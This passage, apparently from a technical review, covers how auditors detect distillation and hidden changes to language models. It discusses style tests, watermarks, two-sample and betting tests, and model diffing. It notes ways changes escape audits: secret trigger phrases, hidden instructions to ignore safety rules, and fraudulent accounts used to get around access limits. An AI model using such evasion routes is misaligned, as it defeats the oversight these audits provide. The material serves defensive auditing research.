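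Requiring agreement lets the test reject a text, which improves on a plain closed-set classifier. But the 0.04% is how often the classifiers mislabel a text, not how often a model that never trained on OpenAI's outputs would happen to write like one that did. Phi-4 is also a poor comparison. Microsoft says OpenAI's GPT-4 was a teacher of the Phi models, so the test missed the OpenAI style in a model with a known OpenAI teacher. And Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed most replies by an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, to Phi-4 rather than to ChatGPT.

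The next claim was about R1-0528, the update that DeepSeek released in May 2025. *Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) reports Paech's finding that the model's slop profile had moved away from OpenAI's models and towards Google's Gemini. Paech inferred that DeepSeek had probably switched to Gemini for its synthetic training text. A change between two releases is better evidence than a single resemblance because the older release serves as a baseline. But the change still can't show whether DeepSeek queried Gemini directly or used a dataset that someone else had made with it.

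DeepSeek answered the OpenAI allegation in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on R1. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company's researchers told referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model was trained on the web and would have taken in any AI-generated text there. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure that R1 had not used OpenAI's examples, but thought other labs' replications made it likely that DeepSeek's recipe worked without them. The replications are evidence that DeepSeek did not need such examples, which is weaker than evidence that it did not use them.

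DeepSeek's denial and the Copyleaks result can both be true. The denial covers reasoning examples, and R1 could have picked up an OpenAI-like style from web pages or other training text. The denial also concerns the January model, so it does not address Paech's claim about R1-0528 and Gemini.

People sometimes point out that DeepSeek's models introduce themselves as ChatGPT. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much later model, did so in 64% of fresh conversations. Tian concluded that such self-reports are useless for identification, because he could make every substitute model in the study claim to be some other model just by changing its instructions.

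### Rival explanations for a resemblance

The simplest alternative to deliberate distillation is that a model picked up another model's style from AI text on the web. If that were the whole explanation, models from many developers should have gradually come to write more like ChatGPT as its prose spread online. A sudden shift in one developer's models is hard to explain this way.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports such a shift. The researchers asked frontier models to name the lab behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the Chinese developer Moonshot for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of texts by Kimi K2.6. But for the next release, Kimi K3, Fable 5.2 and two other frontier models named Claude at least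 89% of the time. They did the same with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

A detector may also name a famous model when it can't identify a style. Desai and colleagues checked for this by examining the detectors' explanations. For most open-weight models mislabelled as Claude, the explanations cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that the detectors were defaulting to a famous name. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, as the detectors described the same dry wit in their texts as in Claude's. A separate stylometric analysis found the same shifts even after the researchers removed the dense style that recent models share, which makes general convergence a less likely explanation for these two models.

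Shared datasets are harder to rule out. Breunig notes that many models now name their fantasy heroines "Elara", and argues that developers who share datasets, or generate new ones with the same models, will produce models that write alike. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative. A developer might also download a public collection of Claude's replies without opening an account with Anthropic. In that case a style test would correctly identify where the text came from, but not who collected it.

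A model can take on another model's style without any training on its outputs. When Tian had models continue conversations that a different model had begun, a classifier's log-odds for the model that began the conversation rose by 6.5 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 600. Much of this increase seems to come from imitating the style of the earlier turns. When a third model paraphrased those turns, the increase shrank by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model did the paraphrasing. An auditor should therefore use fresh conversations, and be wary of a service whose hidden instructions or sample answers another model may have written.

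### Accusations in 2026

The detailed accusations of 2026 are based on account records. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese developer MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It identified the companies by IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and matched some of the metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

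In the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, as Just Security reports. Anthropic also accused Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, of distilling Claude through nearly 29 million exchanges on nearly 25,000 accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In September, the NSA (2026) and two other US agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also describes fraudulent accounts and the routing of traffic.

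Other accusations met doubt or came with less detail. US officials accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, but researchers saw a lack of evidence, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot in September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In October, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covered reports that both companies had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

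Account records can show that a company collected a model's replies, but not that it trained a particular product on them. The product's style can suggest that this training happened, without showing that the company collected the replies. The two kinds of evidence together make a stronger case than either alone, and they are consistent for Kimi K3.

The detector results match Anthropic's account less well for MiniMax. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected nearly four times as much from Claude as Moonshot did, yet Desai and colleagues' detectors attributed most texts by MiniMax M3 and M3.1 Flash to GPT and found few or no Claude traits. The detectors gave similar results for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. The US advisory accuses both companies of distilling GPT-5 as well, which could explain the GPT traits. MiniMax's models may lack Claude traits because, according to Anthropic, the company mainly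 sought coding and tool use, and learning those from Claude need not change how a model writes a story. To detect that kind of distillation, an auditor should probably compare code and tool calls rather than prose.

### Tests with a valid p-value

Style scores can't easily be converted into a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the innocent explanation (the null hypothesis) is true. To calculate it, an auditor would have to know how often two models come to resemble each other through the web, shared datasets or convergence, and nobody has a fair sample of such cases. The 74.2% in the Copyleaks test is a share of texts, so it shouldn't be read as a p-value.

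Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by using the order of the training examples, which developers normally shuffle at random. Models remember recent examples better than earlier ones, so a finished model holds a faint trace of that order. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model, or the suspect text, is statistically independent of the developer's training run. If so, any correlation between the suspect's behaviour and the shuffled order is due to chance. Even a model trained on the same documents in a different order should not be flagged, and one that the researchers tried showed almost no correlation.

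In the query setting, the developer measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of $n$ training examples. The test statistic is the rank correlation $\rho$ between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. Under the null hypothesis,

$$t = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

follows a known distribution, Student's $t$ with $n-2$ degrees of freedom. The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With $\rho = 0.01$, 10,000 examples give a $t$ of 1.0 and a p-value of 0.16, which is no evidence of anything. A million examples give a $t$ of 10 and a p-value of around $10^{-23}$. Comparing the suspect's probabilities with those of an unrelated reference model cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

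In the text-only setting, the developer has some text and no access to the model that wrote it. The researchers tried two approaches. One counts how many eight-token sequences the text shares with each successive batch of training data, and checks whether later batches match more often. The other repeats the last part of the training run several times on reshuffled data, and checks whether the original model predicts the text better than the retrained copies do.

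| Test | Text needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the suspect model | 100,000 tokens (Pythia models) or 5 million (OLMo models) | p-value of about $10^{-8}$ or less for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned models |
| Text only, shared sequences | 1.28 million tokens | Median p-value of 0.025 for an unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Text only, reshuffled copies | 320 tokens | Approximate p-value below 0.001 for a tiny model trained on children's stories |
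| Text only, reshuffled copies | 640 tokens | Median approximate p-value of 0.0014 for a 7-billion-parameter model |

The median makes the last result look more solid than it is. The researchers had only two reshuffled copies to compare with, and the middle half of the p-values ran from about $10^{-6}$ to 0.06. In the experiments on tiny models, the test also lost power once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

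The larger limitation for a distillation dispute is that the suspect models in these experiments were fine-tuned copies of the developer's own model. A student from another model family shares none of the teacher's weights. It would still violate the null hypothesis, because its training text depended on the teacher's training run, but the trace of the training order would have to carry over into the teacher's wording and then into the student's. That trace would probably be far too faint to detect with a practical amount of text. The text-only test seems better suited to checking whether the teacher wrote a leaked training dataset. Both uses require the developer to have kept the training order, and outsiders can check the result only if the developer discloses at least part of that order.

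### Markers planted in advance

A developer who expects copying can create the random trace deliberately. vTune, a method from 2024, did this for a different purpose, to let customers check that a fine-tuning service had trained on their data. The customer in effect plants a harmless backdoor by adding a few examples that pair an unusual trigger with a randomly chosen response, then tries the triggers on the finished model.

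Suppose the customer chose each of five responses at random from 1,000 equally likely phrases. A model that never saw the data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching each response, and about a $10^{-8}$ chance of matching three or more. This holds whatever else the model trained on, as long as the customer chose the phrases at random and kept them secret.

To catch a distiller, the teacher's owner has to put the marker into the teacher's replies. Jang and colleagues list several newer ways to do this or to hinder copying, including fingerprints trained into the model, altered reasoning traces and watermarks. A typical watermark slightly raises the probability of tokens in a secret half of the vocabulary, and that half changes from token to token. A student trained on such replies may pick up part of this preference. By chance, about 5,000 of 10,000 tokens from the student would fall in the favoured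 half. If 5,250 do, the excess is five standard deviations and the p-value is about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, treating the tokens as independent coin tosses.

A marker can't help trace replies that a competitor collected before the owner added it, so markers can't settle the argument about the original R1. Later training can also remove markers. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning often destroys a watermark in the base model, and Jang and colleagues leave open whether watermarks survive later training as well as grammatical habits do.

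### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a student learning a teacher's habits from text in which those habits are not visible, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They deleted any reply that contained anything else, and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists without the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

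With Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student and wolves as the animal, training a rank-32 LoRA adapter raised the share of replies mentioning a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. When the researchers tested the rank-32 student without the standard Qwen opening instruction used in training, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of replies. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, never transferred, and neither did any preference in Llama 3.1.

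Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. That may be too broad, because Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. But the effect clearly doesn't happen every time one model learns from another.

Cloud and colleagues also found that the trait did not pass between models built on different base models. A plausible reason is that the love of wolves slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to produce, and a student with the same weights can most easily copy those digits by acquiring the same love of wolves. In a student with different weights, the digits have no such link to wolves. If so, subliminal learning is unlikely to explain why a Kimi model writes like Claude, and the Kimi model probably learned that style from text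 in which it was visible.

When models share a base, the effect makes it harder to infer a model's training data from its behaviour. A student that keeps bringing up wolves may have been trained only on numbers, so an auditor who read the whole training set would find no mention of wolves. The data still carries a statistical signal of the trait. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding the tokens where teacher and student made different predictions removed the effect, so an auditor with the data and the right reference model could look for the trait in those tokens. An auditor with only the student would first have to test it with the same opening instruction it was trained with, because the preference might not appear otherwise.

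## Testing whether a model has been changed

An auditor can test whether a model has changed without knowing what it learned or from whom. A regulator that approved a model may want to know whether the company still runs it, and a customer may want to know whether a hosting company serves the weights the developer published. Each can collect replies from a trusted reference and from the suspect model, then decide whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem.

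*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formulates the problem for language models as a hypothesis test. The auditor picks a set of prompts and samples replies from the reference model $P$ and the suspect model $Q$. The null hypothesis is that $P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$ for every reply $y$ to every prompt $x$ in the set. A good test rarely rejects this hypothesis when it is true and has high power, meaning it is likely to reject the hypothesis when the models differ.

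### Choosing the statistic, the prompts and the sample size

The test needs a number that grows as the two sets of replies drift apart. Gao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which checks whether replies resemble others from the same model more than they resemble replies from the other model. For a similarity measure $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

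For the kernel $k$, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two replies have the same token. Counting only exact matches would work poorly, because long replies almost never repeat word for word. To get a p-value, an auditor can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups many times, and see how often the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups is at least as large as the MMD between the original two sets.

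With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, this test had a median power of 77.4%, at a 5% false-positive rate, to detect quantisation (storing weights with fewer bits to save money) and watermarking.

The prompts don't have to match the subject of the secret training. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. Power was above 50% after one pass through the data, though it rose faster when the training text also came from Wikipedia.

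Some prompts are far more sensitive to changes in a model than others. In the dessert example, the greedy answer stayed "fruit", but if "fruit" and "cake" had started out tied, the same training would have made it "cake" every time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls prompts with such ties border inputs. It proves that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become very easy to detect on border inputs and almost undetectable on prompts where one answer is clearly the most likely.

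To find border inputs, they sent each of many very short prompts three times at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider). Querying five such prompts three times each detected small alterations to nine open models with an AUROC of 0.9, while the MMD test reached 0.61 at a similar cost. Using several prompts reduces false alarms. An unchanged model that is tied between two answers will give the same one all three times in a quarter of cases, which looks just like a change. This happens on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests.

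The sample size depends mostly on how small a change the auditor wants to detect. To detect a rise in "cake" from 20% to 33% of sampled answers, an auditor needs about 180 answers from each model for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. Detecting a rise half as large takes nearly four times as many answers.

No such simple formula exists for whole replies, but a small pilot can show how many queries are needed. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask models for random numbers, because each model has its own biases in "random" choices. They measure how quickly the chance of ranking two known models wrongly falls with each extra query, and use this to set the number of queries before contacting the suspect model. For example, if that chance is 41% with one query and each extra query reduces it by 18%, 20 queries bring it below 1%.

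### Behavioural shift auditing

A test for any difference at all may be too broad for a regulator who mainly cares whether a model has become more toxic. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test one chosen behaviour, and let the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The procedure treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the model has changed:

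1. The auditor sends the same prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
2. A scoring program rates each reply from 0 to 1. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues used Perspective API, a classifier that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. Call the two scores $b_t$ and $b'_t$.
3. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier pairs of scores, sets the bet. If the two models' scores have differed so far, it has learned to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline.
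4. The gambler's wealth $W$, which starts at 1, changes by a factor that depends on the new pair:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi_{t-1}(b_t) - \phi_{t-1}(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

5. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, the auditor declares a change. For a false-positive rate $\alpha$ of 5%, that means a wealth of 20. Otherwise the network trains on the new pair too, and the auditor sends another prompt.

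Suppose the tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero and each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by either 1.3 or 0.7. Starting from 1, three wins and a loss bring the wealth to 1.54. If the model has changed enough for 70% of the bets to win, the wealth reaches 20 after roughly 40 pairs. If nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and the wealth usually shrinks.

The auditor may check the wealth after every query because the 5% limit covers the whole run. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and leaves on reaching 20 has an average final wealth of at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Ville's inequality is the general result that, under the null hypothesis, the probability of the wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An ordinary p-value lacks this guarantee, since each extra check is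 another chance for it to fall below 0.05 by luck.

Richter and colleagues compared the two approaches on three unchanged models, with 24 runs per model, checking after every 25 samples up to 4,000. A repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard two-sample test, raised false alarms in two runs (8.3%) for each of two models. The betting test raised one false alarm (4.2%) on one model and none on the other two. Because there were so few runs, the mathematics behind the betting test is a better reason to trust it than this experiment is.

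*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that the same kind of guarantee can hold when the auditor uses earlier results to choose what to sample next. For example, an auditor who gets a suspicious reply about medicine could ask more questions about medicine without invalidating the test.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows small changes to pass. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap in $\phi$ that any permitted network could produce. If the true distance is at most $\epsilon$, the numerator averages at most $1 + \epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so the gambler still can't expect to profit.

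| Comparison | Tolerance | Replies per model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and ten copies with its safety training removed | 0 | Up to 2,000 | Flagged in almost 80% of runs, even for the copies closest to the original |
| Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, each against itself | 0 | Up to 4,000 | Flagged in under 5% of runs |
| Llama 3 8B and five copies fine-tuned on ordinary tasks | 0.0038 | Up to 4,000 | All five flagged in every run |
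| Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, scored on translation | 0.0072 | About 100 | Flagged in nearly every run |

The researchers set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance they estimated when they changed only Llama's sampling settings. This method is sensible, but the estimate kept growing as they used more data. An auditor should therefore estimate the tolerance with about as many samples as the test will use.

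The five copies in the third comparison had learned tasks such as grammar labelling and turning code into text, and all of them became more toxic on average. One was more toxic than a version of Llama trained to refuse less. So even a confirmed rise in toxicity doesn't show that anyone trained the model to be toxic.

The test can detect only changes in what the scoring program measures. An auditor who scores toxicity will miss a new habit of flattery unless it affects the toxicity scores. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed to find backdoors.

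This method needs paired replies from the baseline as well. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a single stream of text by comparing each new item with a fixed set of earlier ones. In theory, its guarantee holds only as that set grows very large, but 30 items were enough in the paper's experiments. The guarantee is also different. With the threshold at 1,000, an unchanged stream should run for at least 1,000 items on average before a false alarm, so a monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise one.

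### The rank-based uniformity test

An auditor who is not looking for a particular behaviour can check how typical each of the suspect model's replies is of the reference model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025, revised March 2026), Zhu, Ye and colleagues send each of 100 prompts once to the suspect and 100 times to the reference.

They score every reply by its log-rank. For each token, they look up its place in the reference model's list of predictions (1 for the most probable token), take the logarithm and average over the reply. A low score means that the reference model would have found the wording predictable. Next they find where the suspect's reply falls among the 100 reference replies to the same prompt:

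$$r = \frac{(\text{number of lower scores}) + U \times (\text{number of ties})}{100}$$

where $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If 62 reference replies score lower and four tie, $r$ lands somewhere between 0.62 and 0.66.

If nobody has changed the model, its reply is just one more draw from the same pool and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts the ranks should then spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the suspect chooses words that the reference considers unlikely, they bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the sorted ranks $r_{(1)}, \dots, r_{(n)}$ lie from an even spread:

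$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

The auditor needs only text from the suspect model and can get it by asking ordinary user questions, which a provider would struggle to recognise as a test. For the reference model, the auditor needs the weights, or at least the full token predictions, so outsiders can't use this method to check a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

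Zhu and colleagues measured how often a test detects a provider who sends only some queries to the altered model. They plotted this detection rate, called power, against the share of queries sent to the altered model, from none to all, and reported the area under the curve. A test that flagged 5% of cases at random would score 0.05.

| Alteration | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation, Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
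| 4-bit quantisation, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit quantisation, Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 8-bit quantisation, same three models | 0.049 to 0.132 | 0.043 to 0.158 |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, Mistral and Gemma | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Hidden system prompts (instructions that the provider adds before the user's message) were easy to detect. Mild quantisation was almost undetectable, and for Gemma and Mistral the rank test did no better than flagging at random.

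The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral with LoRA on 500 examples, either harmless instructions or harmful answers. The rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data and outperformed the MMD test throughout. It did so for both kinds of data, so a positive result does not show whether the new data was harmful.

### Tracking log-probabilities

When a provider returns token probabilities, a test can be much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values vary even when the model hasn't changed, because servers process requests in batches of different sizes and on different machines, so the researchers repeat the query and average each token's log-probability. To compare two periods, they take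 the mean absolute difference between the averages and compute a p-value by shuffling the samples between the periods.

This method reached an AUROC of 0.915 in detecting 290 small alterations to five open models, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146. The method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one small Qwen model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a full fine-tuning step.

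The researchers then tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had asked providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two did not reply. Nobody outside those companies knows how many of the changes came from new weights and how many from new software. The border-input method found eight changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different one, according to its public changelog.

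Log-probability tracking also has limited reach, since only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities.

### How many replies it takes to see a rare behaviour

All these tests work best on changes that affect many answers. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to recommend a particular company in 1% of its answers. A test with 100 queries has a 37% chance of producing none of these recommendations.

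If a behaviour appears in a share $q$ of replies, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent replies is $(1-q)^n$. To see it at least once with 95% probability, an auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

| Rate of the behaviour | Replies needed | Approximation $3/q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

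An auditor can also use the formula to put an upper limit on the rate of a behaviour they haven't seen. If the behaviour appears in none of 3,000 replies, they can say with 95% confidence that its rate on those kinds of prompts is below about 0.1%.

Seeing a behaviour once is enough to show that a model has been changed only if the reference model never behaves that way. If the reference model recommends the company in 1% of replies and the suspect model does so in 2%, telling them apart takes about 2,300 replies from each model for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate. The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears, which is difficult without knowing what to look for.

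The rate $q$ depends on the prompts. A model that recommends the company in half of its answers about travel insurance may never do so in answers about cooking, so choosing relevant prompts can help far more than adding queries. If the behaviour appears only after a secret phrase that none of the prompts contains, $q$ is zero and no number of replies will reveal it.

### Harmless causes of a difference

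Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the two sets of replies differ by more than chance would explain, but not whether anyone fine-tuned the model, or on what. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers that sold the same model, and their test found a difference in 14. They attribute the differences to quantisation and variations in the low-level code that runs the models.

| Harmless cause | Control |
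|---|---|
| Different temperature, sampling cut-offs or repetition penalties | Set them explicitly, and test the reference under a range of plausible settings |
| Quantisation | Compare the suspect with the reference at every acceptable precision |
| Different chips, software or server load | Compare known identical copies on different hardware, and spread queries over several days |
| A new system prompt | Run the reference with the provider's published or default prompt |
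| Changes to retrieval, tools or refusal filters | Switch off retrieval and tools where possible, and analyse refusals separately |
| Spaces, line breaks or special characters | Clean both sets of replies in the same way |
| A different mix of prompts | Send the same prompts to both models |
| A change in the scoring program | Rescore the old and new replies together with one fixed version |
| An announced update or a temporary fault | Read the changelog, ask the provider, and repeat the test later |

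Some of these causes have misled real tests. In the trials by Zhu and colleagues, the MMD test flagged a Mistral model served by Hugging Face every time because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. When they restored the space, the test flagged the model 21% of the time. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure at their peak degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although nobody had retrained the model.

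Auditors can easily overlook changes in the scoring program. *Who Drifted* (2026) deals with language models that grade other models' replies and whose grading changes over time. An auditor can't tell such a change from a change in the suspect model without rescoring the old replies. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users' prompts and the documents a system retrieves can also shift after release, so an auditor who monitors live traffic may detect a change in the users rather than in the model.

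To allow for differences in numerical precision, Gao and colleagues compared each commercial endpoint with both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. If an endpoint does serve one of these versions, the test against that version already limits the false-positive rate, so using two tests requires no further correction. They still flagged 11 of 31 endpoints.

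Allowing for more legitimate causes of variation makes real changes harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) calibrated several tests on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, penalties and default prompts. After this calibration, neither the rank test nor the MMD test could use 200 queries to detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model.

The paper's own method first finds the temperature at which the whole batch of replies looks most typical of the claimed model. It then counts the replies that still look very unusual. With the same 200 queries, it detected the main cheaper substitutes in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and the type of request. For each of the 26 endpoints that served the claimed model, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time.

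That method is suited to catching a provider who mixes in replies from another model. It may work less well against mild fine-tuning that shifts every reply slightly, because adjusting the temperature could account for part of the shift. No control in the table can rule out harmless fine-tuning, such as training on customer-service conversations. To tell harmless fine-tuning from something worse, the auditor has to find out what changed.

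## Describing the change from text alone

The auditor has to describe what changed, for example "the suspect gives more dangerous advice than the reference". Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing. An auditor with black-box access does this by sending both models the same prompts and looking for patterns in the replies.

### From paired replies to a hypothesis

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing the change from text alone. Both start with one reply from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and end with hypotheses of the form "the suspect does X more".

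In one method, a language model reads the replies:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two replies and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
2. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as remarks about the same trait. It then groups remarks with similar meanings.
3. Gemini summarises each group in one testable sentence.
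4. The software restores the names and assigns the trait to whichever model most of the remarks named. It discards the group if that majority is below 65%.

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, few of them active at once. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the finished replies, so the auditor doesn't need the suspect's activations. The SAE records which features each reply activates in the reader, and software picks out the features that are active for many more of one model's replies than the other's. Gemini labels these features by comparing texts that activate each one with texts that don't, and turns the labels into hypotheses.

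Kempf and colleagues gave the reader the prompt as well as the reply. The meaning of a reply such as "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

### Frequency and accuracy

A language model can find something to say about almost any two piles of text, so each hypothesis needs a test on new replies. Kempf and colleagues used 500 further prompts. For each one, a judge model sees the hypothesis $h$, the prompt and the two replies in random order. It answers that one reply fits the hypothesis better, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. Let $J_i$ be 1 if the judge picks the right model on prompt $i$, −1 if it picks the wrong one and 0 if it picks neither. Over $n$ prompts,

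$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}{n} \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J_i = 1\}|}{|\{i : J_i \neq 0\}|}$$

The frequency $f$ is how often the behaviour appears. The accuracy is how often it points to the right model when it appears, and 50% is no better than guessing.

Earlier work used a single score, roughly the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones, which equals $f(h) \times (2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1)$. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. An auditor should treat these differently, because a rare behaviour that always comes from the suspect may be what the audit is meant to find.

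### Three trials

Kempf and colleagues first tested a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods revealed that it gave harmful advice. The language-model method produced the plainest hypothesis, that the model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", which had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. This means the judge saw the behaviour on 17 of the 500 prompts and picked the right model every time. Random guessing would get all 17 right about once in 130,000 attempts.

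Only the SAE method detected a preference for aggressive growth strategies, often in business or finance, which was the finding closest to the subject of the training data. The fine-tuned model's replies were also much shorter, averaging 68.1 tokens against 495.8, but only the language-model method detected this.

The next model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Both methods missed this. The assumption appeared when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding, but a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out. The researchers sampled 200 replies to each of those 57 prompts from both the original and the fine-tuned model. They found the assumption in under 7% of replies from either model, with no significant difference between the two. A larger set of 513 promising prompts gave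 the same result.

The judge was also unreliable on this question. It treated the phrase "especially for women" as a sign of the assumption in one reply about packing for Morocco but as neutral in another.

The last trial compared a stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Google had not documented the differences between them. Both methods detected more tables and headings in the preview's replies. A direct count confirmed the change, with Markdown tables in 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations in 5.2% and 11.1%. But the average hypothesis was only 63.4% accurate for the language-model method and 72.3% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for both on the two fine-tuned models.

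### Side effects and purpose

The hypotheses from the language-model method look surprisingly similar for the two fine-tuned models, although their training had nothing in common.

| Hypothesis about the fine-tuned model | Risky-finance model: accuracy, frequency | Female-user model: accuracy, frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Gives shorter replies | 94.2%, 82.6% | 97.3%, 83.0% |
| Makes up facts more often | 71.3%, 39.1% | 72.0%, 26.5% |
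| Gives harmful advice | 100%, 3.4% | Not among the main findings |
| Assumes the user is a woman | Not part of the training | Missed |

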